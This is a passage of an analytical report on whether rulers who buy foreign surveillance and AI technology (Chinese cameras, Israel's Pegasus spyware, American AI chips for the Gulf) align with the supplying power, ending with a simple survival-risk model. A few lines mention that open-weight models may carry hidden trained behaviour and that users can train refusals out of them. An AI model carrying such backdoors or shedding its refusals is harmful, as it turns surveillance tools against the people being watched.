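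Carter and Carter also found that countries with a coup attempt in the previous year were no more likely than others to receive Huawei projects. This would make sense if rulers think such equipment does little to protect them from their own officers, but governments recovering from a coup attempt may also have had other priorities or less money.

### Language models

Neither dataset extends beyond 2021, so both predate ChatGPT and the spread of large language models. A police force that records thousands of calls would otherwise need people to read or listen to them, but a language model can translate and summarise the transcripts and pick out those that mention a protest. It could also explain a Chinese manual to an officer in Nairobi. Some governments that lacked the skill to use their equipment may therefore be able to use it now.

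There are a few documented attempts to use language models this way. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed the tool sent Chinese security services reports on protests in Western countries. In October 2025 the company described a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help drafting a proposal for a system to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other people deemed high-risk. These cases are evidence of what officials and contractors wanted to build, but not of how well it worked, and both concern China rather than the governments that import its technology.

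Language models can also create work for a ruler's censors, since citizens may ask them about forbidden subjects. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe Chinese rules that require providers of generative AI to verify users' identities, control content and have people review politically sensitive functions. China has the companies and officials to enforce such rules. A smaller state whose citizens use foreign models would have to block those models or ask the supplier for help. More capable models could make that help more valuable.

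## Does buying a power's surveillance tools bring a government to its side?

Governments that buy a power's surveillance tools do not usually align with it as a result. Most of the trade looks like ordinary commerce, and many governments take security help from both China and the United States. Suppliers do sometimes gain influence, especially when the buyer could not easily replace what they sell. The best-documented example is Israel's licensing of the spyware Pegasus, but the buyers also had other reasons to do what Israel wanted.

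### Telling a customer from a partner

A contract for police cameras is weak evidence that a government has aligned with the supplying power. Better evidence would be the government doing something for that power that it did not do before.

| What the government does | Why it suggests alignment | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes with the supplier at the United Nations | It lends the supplier political support | It already agreed, or it wanted aid or trade |
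| Lets the supplier use a military base | It risks being drawn into the supplier's wars | The rent |
| Buys the supplier's weapons | Its army will need the supplier's parts and training for years | The price, or a lack of other sellers |
| Shares intelligence | It trusts the supplier with secrets | Both governments fear the same terrorist group |
| Turns down a rival's offers | It gives something up | The rival's terms were worse |

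Turning down a rival is usually the most convincing of these signs, because a government that keeps buying from everyone has not chosen a side. A vote is the least convincing, because a government gives up little by casting it.

A government may buy surveillance tools from a foreign power because the two were already close. In *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Greitens (2025) described research she did with Edward Goldring on who receives Chinese surveillance technology. The strongest predictor was whether a country had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. Even if China's customers are friendlier to it than other countries are, that doesn't show that the technology won them over, because the partnership may have come first. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020)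 found that countries with high crime rates were also more likely to adopt the technology.

### How a supplier could gain influence

Suppliers may gain influence through maintenance. Spyware needs constant updates because phone companies keep closing the security holes it exploits. Cameras can keep recording without the supplier's help, although they become harder to repair. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics?* argues that Huawei and ZTE have positioned themselves well to win later upgrade contracts, which makes buyers more dependent on Chinese systems. But any company would want those contracts, and the dependence becomes political only if Beijing uses it to demand something.

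A supplier might also gain access to the buyer's data. The best-known allegation concerns the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, where China had built the computer network. In 2017 the organisation's technicians reportedly noticed that data was moving to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. China denied it. A Chinese law passed that year requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work, so Beijing could ask them for a foreign customer's data, but the law is not evidence that it has. A ruler would have reason to worry about this, because his police files show whom he fears and may contain proof of his abuses. There is no well-documented case of a supplier using such files to make a government change sides.

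Loans are a weaker source of influence than they appear. China's Export-Import Bank often subsidises surveillance systems with cheap credit, but China Observers notes that Chinese lenders prefer creditworthy countries with natural resources to the poorest and most distressed ones. A creditworthy government can usually borrow elsewhere if the lender makes demands.

A supplier's most direct threat is to cut off supply. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (The National, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, stopped shipments to the region in November 2026. American export controls were meant to stop China from getting AI technology in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, not to win over their governments. So a country can lose its supply because of a quarrel between other powers.

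### Pegasus and Israel's diplomacy

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone, copies what is on it and can switch on its camera and microphone. Israel's defence ministry must approve every foreign sale, so the government can offer or withhold the spyware. The case that Israel traded licences for diplomatic gains rests mainly on a January 2022 *New York Times* investigation. According to the newspaper's summary, quoted by All Israel News, Mexico and Panama shifted their positions in key United Nations votes after getting Pegasus, and sales of the spyware helped in negotiating the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that normalised Israel's relations with several Arab states.

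The most detailed episode concerns Saudi Arabia, which bought Pegasus in 2017 for a $55 million installation fee. When the licence expired, Israel's defence ministry refused to renew it because of abuses, apparently meaning Saudi agents' murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. NSO could no longer maintain the software, and the Saudi systems began to crash. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom’s NSO spyware license* reports, citing the *New York Times*, that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister at the time, who ordered the ministry to fix the problem. An official called NSO that night, Pegasus was soon working again, and a courier brought the signed permit the next morning. In exchange, according to the same account, the crown prince opened Saudi airspace to Israeli flights.

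Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered foreign leaders such systems in return for political or other achievements, and said the defence ministry approved and supervised all sales, as the law required. NSO said it sold Pegasus only to governments, to fight crime and terrorism, and had no control over how they used it and no access to the data they collected.

Accounts of the timing differ, and the timing affects what Israel gained. The Times of Israel places the telephone call before the announcement of the Abraham Accords. Ynet, another Israeli news site, puts the ministry's refusal about a month after the signing. By then Saudi Arabia had already begun to let Israeli planes fly over its territory, so on Ynet's account the renewal preserved an existing concession rather than winning a new one.

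The episode is better evidence of dependence than of alignment. The crown prince had to ask a personal favour of Israel, which his country did not recognise, because an Israeli ministry had let a permit lapse. But Saudi Arabia did not join the accords, and Israel wanted the flights at least as much as he wanted the software. Israel had also encouraged NSO and two other companies to keep working with Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi's murder, according to officials and company insiders cited by BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records. Israel's eagerness to keep Saudi Arabia as a customer made any threat to cut it off less convincing.

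Panama sided with Israel at the United Nations before it bought Pegasus, the Israeli spyware that supposedly won its support. In November 2009, a few months after President Ricardo Martinelli took office, Panama voted against a resolution that endorsed a critical report on the war in Gaza. His government ordered Pegasus in July 2012 and paid $8 million to monitor up to 300 phones at once. That November, Panama was one of only nine countries to vote against making Palestine a United Nations observer state. Robinson, in *How Israel’s Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate*, also cautions that other factors could have influenced Panama's and Mexico's votes.

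If Panama did trade a vote for spyware, the people in power benefited at the country's expense. *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* (Esquivel Golcher, Jaccard and Blau, 2026) reports that Panamanian investigators looked into the alleged interception of the communications of more than 150 people, including political rivals, journalists and judges. A court acquitted Martinelli in 2021 after finding no evidence that he had ordered it. In 2023 the Supreme Court sentenced two former officials to 50 months in prison.

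The same investigation found that NSO's co-founder, Shalev Hulio, had entered Panama in 2013 on an Israeli diplomatic passport, which raises questions about the company's claim to be independent of the state. Hulio denies having represented Israel. Eitay Mack, an Israeli human rights lawyer, told the reporters that NSO's sales help Israeli intelligence build relationships in countries with no diplomatic ties to Israel.

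Years of secret cooperation over Israeli spyware may have made it easier for the United Arab Emirates and Morocco to normalise relations with Israel in the 2020 Abraham Accords. Both had been using NSO's products since at least 2017, according to a French intelligence memo cited in *Codename “Morgan”* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026). But the United States gave both governments much larger inducements in 2020, when it recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara and offered the Emirates F-35 fighter aircraft. The Emirates and Israel also shared a fear of Iran.

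Morocco denies buying Pegasus. A former Moroccan intelligence officer told Bautista and colleagues that his service got it through an Emirati company and had to call the company's representative in Rabat whenever it needed a software update. The reporters could not verify this, and the representative said he knew nothing about Pegasus.

According to the French memo, NSO, and possibly Israel, very likely knew which phones NSO's customers targeted and even what data they extracted. An expert quoted in OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says* points out that NSO manages part of the system, so outsiders cannot check its promise of confidentiality. If the memo is right, a ruler who uses Pegasus on his own ministers may be revealing to a foreign government which of them he distrusts.

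Morocco and Israel apparently had reasons to cooperate that did not depend on Pegasus. The latest traces of Moroccan hacking with Pegasus date from November 2021, and according to the former officer, other companies came to Rabat in 2022 to offer replacements. Yet the two countries have continued to expand their security partnership since the scandal, as L'Orient Today's *From Pegasus to Gaza* describes.

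### Police from Beijing, weapons from Washington

During the Cold War, a superpower usually helped its clients against both foreign and domestic enemies. Many governments now get these two kinds of help from different suppliers, which Greitens and Kardon (2025) call "security hybridization" in *Security without Exclusivity*. The United States mainly helps its partners defend their territory, while China mainly helps governments control their own populations and prevent threats to their rule. Neither is good at providing what the other offers, so neither can easily insist that a partner choose between them.

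China's approach follows from its idea of national security, which begins with keeping the Communist Party in power. In 2022 Xi Jinping announced the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles and forums through which China promotes its ideas about security abroad. In *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025) argue that the initiative offers an alternative to the Western-led security order partly by avoiding direct competition with that order. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, takes the leading role rather than the army.

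Since 2006, China has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries, according to the Strauss Center's *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (2026). They deal mostly with cross-border crime, drugs and terrorism. In 2024, China's minister of public security promised to train 3,000 foreign police officers over the following year. The courses Greitens lists are modest. One brought 19 Iranian police officials to a Chinese university in 2017, and another gave about ten Russian railway police two weeks of training in 2019.

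Training could matter more than its scale suggests if the officers keep using Chinese methods and equipment. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) argues that the programmes help embed Chinese standards in foreign police forces. A police chief who trained in China may later prefer Chinese suppliers, but it is less clear that he can change his government's foreign policy. According to China Observers, Chinese security agencies work with counterparts in at least 138 countries, more than two-thirds of the United Nations' membership, so this cooperation alone does not show which countries would side with China in a conflict.

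Vietnam cooperates with both powers on security. It disputes parts of the South China Sea with China, and the United States has worked with its defence ministry and coast guard to counter Chinese activities there. But its internal security ministry has increased cooperation with China, and when Xi visited in December 2023, the two governments agreed to work together to protect regime security and prevent "color revolutions". *Does China's Growing Security Outreach Matter?* (Greitens and Kardon, Irregular Warfare Initiative) reports that Vietnam's meetings with China on internal security are far more frequent and senior than those with the United States. Tô Lâm, who used to run the internal security ministry, now leads the country.

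Greitens and Kardon distinguish hybridization from omnibalancing. A ruler who omnibalances appeases one threat to deal with a greater one, whereas Vietnam's leaders have kept their maritime claims and can get help against both threats. Still, the Vietnamese case supports part of David's argument, because the leaders accept help against domestic opponents from the country that most threatens their territory. That would be hard to explain if they cared only about foreign threats.

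Hungary is a less extreme example. In February 2024 it agreed to cooperate with China on policing, although it belongs to NATO and had no apparent intention of leaving (Greitens and Kardon 2024, *Playing Both Sides of the U.S.-Chinese Rivalry*). Some elected governments simply want help with crime. Greitens adds that Chinese assistance often arrives faster and costs less than anything the United States and its allies offer.

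Having two suppliers can endanger the ruler in a new way. If the United States builds up the army while China builds up the police, the two forces may become rivals with different foreign backers. Greitens and Kardon warn that this could raise the risk of a coup in states with weak institutions. A ruler may still want the rivalry, because a strong police force can help protect him from his army.

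### The Gulf's American chips

The United States has been more demanding about AI chips than about police cooperation. It wants Gulf states that buy the chips to limit their use of Chinese technology and keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Chips and data centres can run surveillance software, though they are not surveillance tools in themselves.

The United Arab Emirates resisted a similar demand in 2021, when it suspended talks on buying F-35s over American conditions that reportedly included removing Huawei from its telecoms network. But its leading AI company, G42, later began replacing its Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and national security adviser, so G42's choice was close to a decision by the ruling family.

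This is the clearest sign in the Gulf that access to AI affected a government's choice between the two powers, because G42 gave up Chinese products to get American ones. But the switch covered only G42. Emirati phone networks kept using Huawei equipment, and Greitens and Kardon use the Emirates as their second example of a country that gets defence help from Washington and internal security help from Beijing.

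The American offer has grown since then. In May 2025 the two governments announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for chip exports to the Emirati government and approved companies. These companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

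The new rule also leaves Washington with leverage. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), two Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. An American export control officer works in the country to watch for diverted chips. Mondaq, a legal news service, explains that exports to any company headquartered in China still need a licence wherever the company operates, so the Emirates cannot freely pass the chips to Chinese companies on its territory.

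However, the Emirates' alignment with the United States came before the chips. The rule justifies the better treatment by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the Emirates' designation as a "Major Defense Partner" in 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* also presents the decision as a reward. Hope of getting chips may have encouraged the Emirates to help, but Iran's strikes on Gulf infrastructure gave it a more urgent reason.

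Saudi Arabia has moved in the same direction but received fewer privileges. In November 2025 Humain, its state-backed AI company, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 to both G42 and Humain, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. The approvals came with security and reporting requirements. In July 2026 the Emirates became the first Arab state to join a favoured group of export destinations, according to Ata in *Major US boost for UAE*, so Saudi Arabia was still outside the group.

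Saudi rulers have been less willing to say no to China in advance. Huawei opened a cloud computing centre in Riyadh in 2023. In early 2024 Alat, a state company that invests in electronics, announced a partnership with Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The Saudis were also buying from the United States, and a few months later Alat's chief executive said the company would give up its Chinese partnerships if they became a problem for Washington.

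Humain's latest deal looks mostly commercial. In October 2026 the Saudi company announced up to 84 megawatts of new computing capacity using Nvidia chips, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). By renting computers to an American company, Humain is selling a service as much as seeking protection, and it gives the Americans something to lose if relations break down.

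These agreements remain in force in late 2026, but the politics around them have become less certain. On 16 November the Trump administration issued rules to stop Chinese developers from renting remote access to overseas data centres to train AI on American chips, according to Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Members of Congress are pressing to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals were solid because they rested on agreements between governments. The Gulf states are more immediately worried that Washington will be slower to approve further exports.

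### The American AI exports programme

The United States has also tried to make such deals a general policy. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package includes chips, data centre equipment, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care, education or farming. The government can support approved packages with loans and guarantees. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

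The programme rests on the assumption that whoever supplies a country's AI will have influence there, but it is too recent to test this. Unlike what China sells to police forces, the packages have listed uses that have little to do with keeping a ruler in power. A government might therefore take American AI for its hospitals and keep Chinese cameras on its streets, which would extend the existing division of labour.

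Dependence on American AI may also put some buyers off. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal notes that AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. He also warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with these companies, foreign partners may mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. Each time the United States uses its control over supply to get its way, other governments have more reason to look for alternatives.

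### Realignment, influence or commerce?

Buying Chinese surveillance technology has not moved the Middle East firmly towards China. According to China Observers, China provided 49% of the surveillance technology that Southwest Asia and North Africa imported in 2023, while the United States provided no more than 5%. Yet Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all continued to host American forces.

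China may have gained influence on smaller questions. In 2019 Saudi Arabia and the Emirates signed a letter at the United Nations defending China's policies in Xinjiang, where it has detained large numbers of Muslims. But it would be very hard to show that they signed because they had bought Chinese surveillance tools. China is also a major buyer of Gulf oil, and rulers who dislike foreign criticism of their own prisons had reason to defend another government against it.

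Most likely, ordinary commerce explains most sales, and suppliers have gained additional influence in a few cases. This fits Carter and Carter's finding that market size, cheap equipment and earlier Chinese aid predict Huawei's projects. None of the cases shows a government leaving one patron for another because of the surveillance tools it bought.

How much a supplier gains politically seems to depend on how hard its product is to replace. Many companies sell cameras, so a seller that attached heavy political conditions would lose business to its competitors. Pegasus was harder to replace, at least for a time, and advanced chips are harder still. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, compared with 15% for China. That lead let Washington ask G42 to choose between American chips and its Chinese partners, and G42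 chose the chips.

These findings are tentative because deals of this kind can be kept secret. Only a small group of senior officials took part in Israel's dealings with the Saudis over Pegasus, and the story came out because some of the people involved talked to reporters. Governments may have made similar bargains over Chinese or American systems that nobody has disclosed.

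## Would insecure regimes side with a dominant AI power or resist it?

Many insecure rulers would probably side with a dominant AI power that offered to protect them from rivals at home, as long as they did not expect that power to replace them. A dominant AI power is a state whose lead in AI gives it a large military, economic and intelligence advantage over all others. No state has such an advantage yet. The United States comes closest, but Chinese AI companies are only months behind, and Chinese suppliers already sell insecure rulers much of their surveillance technology.

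On David's reasoning, a ruler would align with a dominant AI power for his own protection if four conditions held:

- His main danger comes from rivals inside the country.
- The power's AI would reduce that danger more than the alternatives would.
- The power is willing to supply it.
- He believes that the power will not remove him.

A ruler might align with the power even if some of these conditions failed, because he feared what it would do if he refused or because he wanted a share of its wealth. That would be bandwagoning rather than omnibalancing, because his domestic rivals would not be a reason for his choice.

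### What others expect

Published forecasts disagree about how other states would respond, largely because they have different states in mind.

The simplest forecast is that states will side with the likely winner. If one country is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, every other country may soon be at its mercy. Governments would therefore want to join it early, while they still had something to bargain with. In return, they might ask for shared access to the AI, the right to check how that country uses it, or a system designed to respect their sovereignty.

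Another forecast is that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance by hacking or even bombing the leader's data centres. Supporters call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The forecast mainly concerns great powers, because few other states could carry out such attacks or withstand the response.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan by Tom Davidson for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Davidson argues that the United States needs these countries' help to stay ahead of China, and that they should give it in return for guaranteed access to the most advanced AI. He says they should be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses.

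The forecast closest to David's theory is that a foreign government or an AI company might help a small group take power in a country that uses advanced AI but does not make it, in exchange for minerals, market access or political alignment. Foreign governments have backed such takeovers before, without AI. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company.

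| Expected response | States it mainly concerns | Whose interests explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking to the likely winner | Those without a leading AI industry | The country's |
| Bargaining together for access | Rich democracies that the leader needs | The country's |
| Sabotaging the leader | Rival great powers | The country's |
| Taking power with foreign help | Those that import their AI | A small group's |

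All four forecasts could come true at once, in different places. But only the one about foreign-backed groups distinguishes between the people in power and the country. The others assume that a government bargains for what its country needs, which could be badly wrong for an insecure regime. A ruler might accept poor access to AI for his country's companies if his bodyguards got good access. A guarantee of sovereignty wouldn't stop his own officers from overthrowing him.

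Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policies that assume governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to technology the United States controls. The criticism is fair for governments that must answer to voters for lost sovereignty, but it applies less to a ruler who can give up some of his country's independence and keep the benefits for himself.

The forecast about foreign-backed groups also gives a sitting ruler a reason to act early. The dominant AI power could help either his own circle or his opponents, so he might align with it to make sure it helps his circle.

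### Is the main danger still at home?

Rulers have usually been in more danger from rivals at home than from foreign states. In the record that Goemans and colleagues compiled, foreign states deposed roughly one leader every two years. In early 2026, foreign forces removed two in eight weeks, when American troops captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February.

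Hackers helped in both operations. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that cyber operations caused a blackout during the raid on Maduro. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that a cyber operation disrupted the mobile phone system near Khamenei's compound so that his guards could not receive warnings.

Two cases are too few to establish a trend. Both men were long-standing enemies of the United States, and both operations also depended on ordinary military force and intelligence. But if AI made it much easier to find and remove a leader, defying the power that had this AI could become more dangerous than keeping a restless army. A ruler who aligned with that power for this reason would be bandwagoning in Walt's sense.

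In coup-prone states such as those of the Sahel, rulers probably still have more to fear from domestic rivals, such as army officers, than from foreign powers. Niger's General Tchiani, for example, faced a mutiny in August 2026, when no great power was openly trying to remove him. The balance of threats is less clear in the Gulf monarchies, which Iran attacked in 2026. Most democracies do not meet the condition for omnibalancing, because their leaders can lose office and retire safely.

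### What is the American lead worth to a ruler?

The United States leads in AI in late 2026, but not by enough to make it the only useful supplier. Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind and attributes this partly to money and a shortage of computing power. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be as long as nine months. He cites export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

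Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, found that Chinese companies were catching up by using their computing power more efficiently. American agencies accused six of them of training on American models, but analysts thought this was not the only explanation for their progress. Anthropic, an American AI company that supports export controls on China, also acknowledges that Chinese labs are not far behind in model intelligence.

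A nine-month lag matters little to a police force that wants to transcribe phone calls or search camera footage. It needs an adequate model, cameras, a control room, trained staff and a way to pay for them. China offers all of these together. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, describes Chinese packages of loans, infrastructure, training and technical help. Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement for such a system on 13 March 2026. Researchers quoted by the magazine say borrowers can get these large loans only if they buy Chinese technology and services. China, rather than the country with the best AI, therefore sells insecure rulers the most complete service.

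The American lead would matter more if AI progress became much faster. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Gultasli interviewed Davidson about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. Davidson thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance of this within five years, and that it could compress ten years of progress into one. At that pace, a nine-month lag would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old rate. China's facial-recognition cameras would still work, but they might be much less powerful than whatever the United States could then offer a client or use against one.

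Much better AI could also help a ruler prevent coups, which cameras do little to stop. A ruler depends on many people to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse or turn on him. Davidson warns that AI can be built for complete obedience, so one leader could command large numbers of AI workers and armed drones. His main concern is the leaders of powerful states, but an insecure ruler has even more reason to want guards that cannot plot. This is speculative, and people would still have to maintain the machines and control access to them. Those people could become as dangerous to the ruler as the guards the machines replaced.

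A ruler can also do without a patron for some purposes. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot switch it off. A ruler could use one to translate intercepted messages or search police files. But a regime that cannot keep its cameras working may struggle to run its own AI, and its engineers would find it very hard to tell whether the developer had trained hidden behaviour into the model. An open-weight model also comes without soldiers, loans or diplomatic support.

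Competition gives the ruler further choices. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts America's three leading AI companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. All the Chinese companies answer to the same government, so having many of them protects a buyer against high prices better than against political pressure. To protect himself against political pressure, he needs suppliers in at least two countries. Greitens and Kardon found that many governments already get police help from Beijing and military help from Washington. A ruler in this position has little reason to commit fully to either side. He would lose this freedom if one power moved so far ahead that the other no longer offered a useful alternative.

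### Would a dominant power supply it?

American rules make advanced AI harder to get for the rulers who might want it most. The United States has eased chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, a rich partner with a long record of military cooperation, but a junta in the Sahel could not expect the same treatment. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the government can now use American market dominance to serve the country's economic and security interests. If Washington does this, it may be more generous to rulers who have something it wants.

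AI companies may also refuse. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal notes that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its model in operations in Iran. The dispute showed that a company can resist even its own government, though the government may penalise it. But the surveillance limits Anthropic insisted on protected Americans, so they offered little protection to people a foreign ruler might want to watch.

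A model can also refuse a particular request, such as to pick out protest organisers from phone records. This would frustrate a police chief who had no other model. But a government that wanted to keep a client ruler in power could ask a company for a version without such limits, and users can remove many refusals from an open-weight model by training it further. So refusals are more likely to push rulers towards other suppliers than to leave them without one.

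A more basic obstacle is that a dominant power might not need clients. Davidson imagines a future in which the United States produces 99% of the world's economic output. Such a country would have little use for a small state's market or army. It would still need energy and minerals, perhaps more than before, so rulers who controlled them would have something to sell, but other rulers might get no offer of support.

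But AI could also make protection cheaper, and so make patrons less likely to abandon rulers. In the earlier example, a successor would keep the patron's base on slightly worse terms, so defending the ruler was worth only 10 to the patron. It cost 20, and the patron abandoned him. If drones and better intelligence cut the cost to 5, the patron would defend him. A dominant AI power might therefore protect some rulers whom earlier patrons would have let fall.

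The same tools could also make clients easier to remove. If the successor offered better terms, the patron in the example would gain 20 by replacing the ruler, and would do so if the operation cost less than that. A ruler who can only be removed by invasion is fairly safe from a patron that would only slightly prefer somebody else. If removing him took only a few messages to the right officers, even a small advantage could be enough. Easier intervention would therefore help rulers whom the patron prefers to their likely successors, and endanger those it would rather replace.

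### Protection that a patron can turn against its client

A surveillance system that a ruler builds against his subjects can help a foreign enemy kill him, as happened in Iran. Kang and Mednick (2026) report in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* that the government installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protests. A person briefed on the Israeli operation told them that Israel had hacked almost all the city's traffic cameras and had been sending the footage to its own servers for years. One camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped work out people's addresses, their routes to work and who protected them. Israel used this information to help find Khamenei on 28 February 2026.

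AI made the footage far more useful because software can now find one person in thousands of hours of video as it comes in, a job that once took teams of analysts weeks or months. A former Israeli security official told Kang and Mednick that such operations also rely on undercover agents and bugged conversations. Their account of the hacking comes from anonymous sources, though Iranian politicians had publicly complained about the hacking before Khamenei's death.

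Israel had to break into a hostile country's network. A patron that supplied the cameras, software and updates would find it much easier to get in, and could use its access in at least three ways.

The patron could secretly watch the ruler. Software that searches officers' calls for signs of a plot also records which officers are unhappy. If the patron can read the results, it knows whom to warn the ruler about and who might replace him.

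The dominant AI power could switch off the system it supplies to a ruler. Saudi Arabia's Pegasus spyware stopped working properly when its licence lapsed. Losing a more advanced system would be more serious, because the ruler might have dismissed the informers and guards it replaced. If his patron disabled his drones on the morning of a coup, he would be worse off than if he had never bought them.

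A dominant AI power could also help a ruler's domestic rivals. The United States told the generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem that it would not obstruct a change of government. A patron with access to a client's communications could privately encourage the right officers and block warnings to the ruler. Uren describes a cruder attempt during the attack on Iran, when a hacked prayer app sent messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons, though there is no evidence that they did.

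This kind of control has limits. Uren found that hacked cameras and phones are most useful before an attack, because targets change their habits and hide afterward. Iran also shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the war. But a patron might need to surprise a client only once to replace him.

A ruler could try to protect himself by keeping the system off the internet, having his own engineers run it, or buying parts from different countries, but each measure also weakens the protection. A system without updates becomes easier for others to hack, and parts from rival suppliers may not work together. If his own engineers run the system, he has to trust them, and Kang and Mednick point out that a single disloyal insider can compromise even a closed network.

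In theory, AI could make a patron's promise not to remove a client ruler believable, which no treaty can fully do. Davidson proposes that middle powers demand a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. A client ruler might similarly ask for AI guards that would obey no order to remove him, even from the power that built them. But Davidson concedes that such a commitment would bind the United States only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off or destroy the computers it runs on. A patron is unlikely to give up that much control to reassure a client. Such guards might also be the worst outcome for the country, because nobody could remove its ruler.

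The available evidence suggests that rulers buy these systems despite the danger. In 2023 DFRLab observed that African leaders kept buying Chinese surveillance tools because the tools were available and affordable, even though they might contain backdoors. Iran continued to rely on its cameras after a group said in 2022 that it had hacked more than 5,000 of them. Guinea signed its agreement 13 days after Khamenei's death, though the negotiations must have begun earlier.

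These rulers may have judged that their own people were the greater danger, as David would expect. They may also have underestimated a risk they could not see. Kang and Mednick quote a security scholar in Qatar who thinks that nobody there had expected traffic cameras to become targeting tools, and that people across the region are now alarmed. If he is right, rulers may find it harder after 2026 to believe that a supplier will not turn on its customers.

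### The survival example again

The earlier example helps show how much risk from a patron a ruler should accept. The endangered ruler faced a domestic risk of 20% and a foreign risk of 1%, so he had a 79.2% chance of surviving the year if he resisted the patron.

If he aligns, the patron's help halves the domestic risk to 10%, so his chance of staying in power is 0.90 × (1 − f), where f is the yearly foreign risk that comes with alignment, including the risk that the patron removes him. Aligning gives him a better chance than not aligning only if f is below 12%.

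This assumes that he can resist almost safely, which might not be true against a dominant AI power. Suppose resisting carries a 10% foreign risk. His chance of surviving the year if he resists falls to 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. If he aligns and the foreign risk is 15%, it is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. He is safer aligning, even with a patron he has good reason to distrust, because defying it is also dangerous.

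The next table gives the highest foreign risk a ruler should accept from alignment. It includes a secure ruler with a domestic risk of 2% and a patron whose AI removes three quarters of the domestic risk instead of half.

| Yearly domestic risk | Share the patron removes | Highest acceptable risk if resisting carries 1% | Highest acceptable risk if resisting carries 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half | 12.0% | 20.0% |
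| 20% | Three quarters | 16.6% | 24.2% |
| 2% | Half | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 2% | Three quarters | 2.5% | 11.4% |

Better protection makes the endangered ruler willing to accept four to five more points of risk from the patron, but hardly changes what the secure ruler will accept. If resisting becomes dangerous, both will accept about eight or nine more points. A power that could punish defiance would therefore attract rulers whether or not they had rivals at home.

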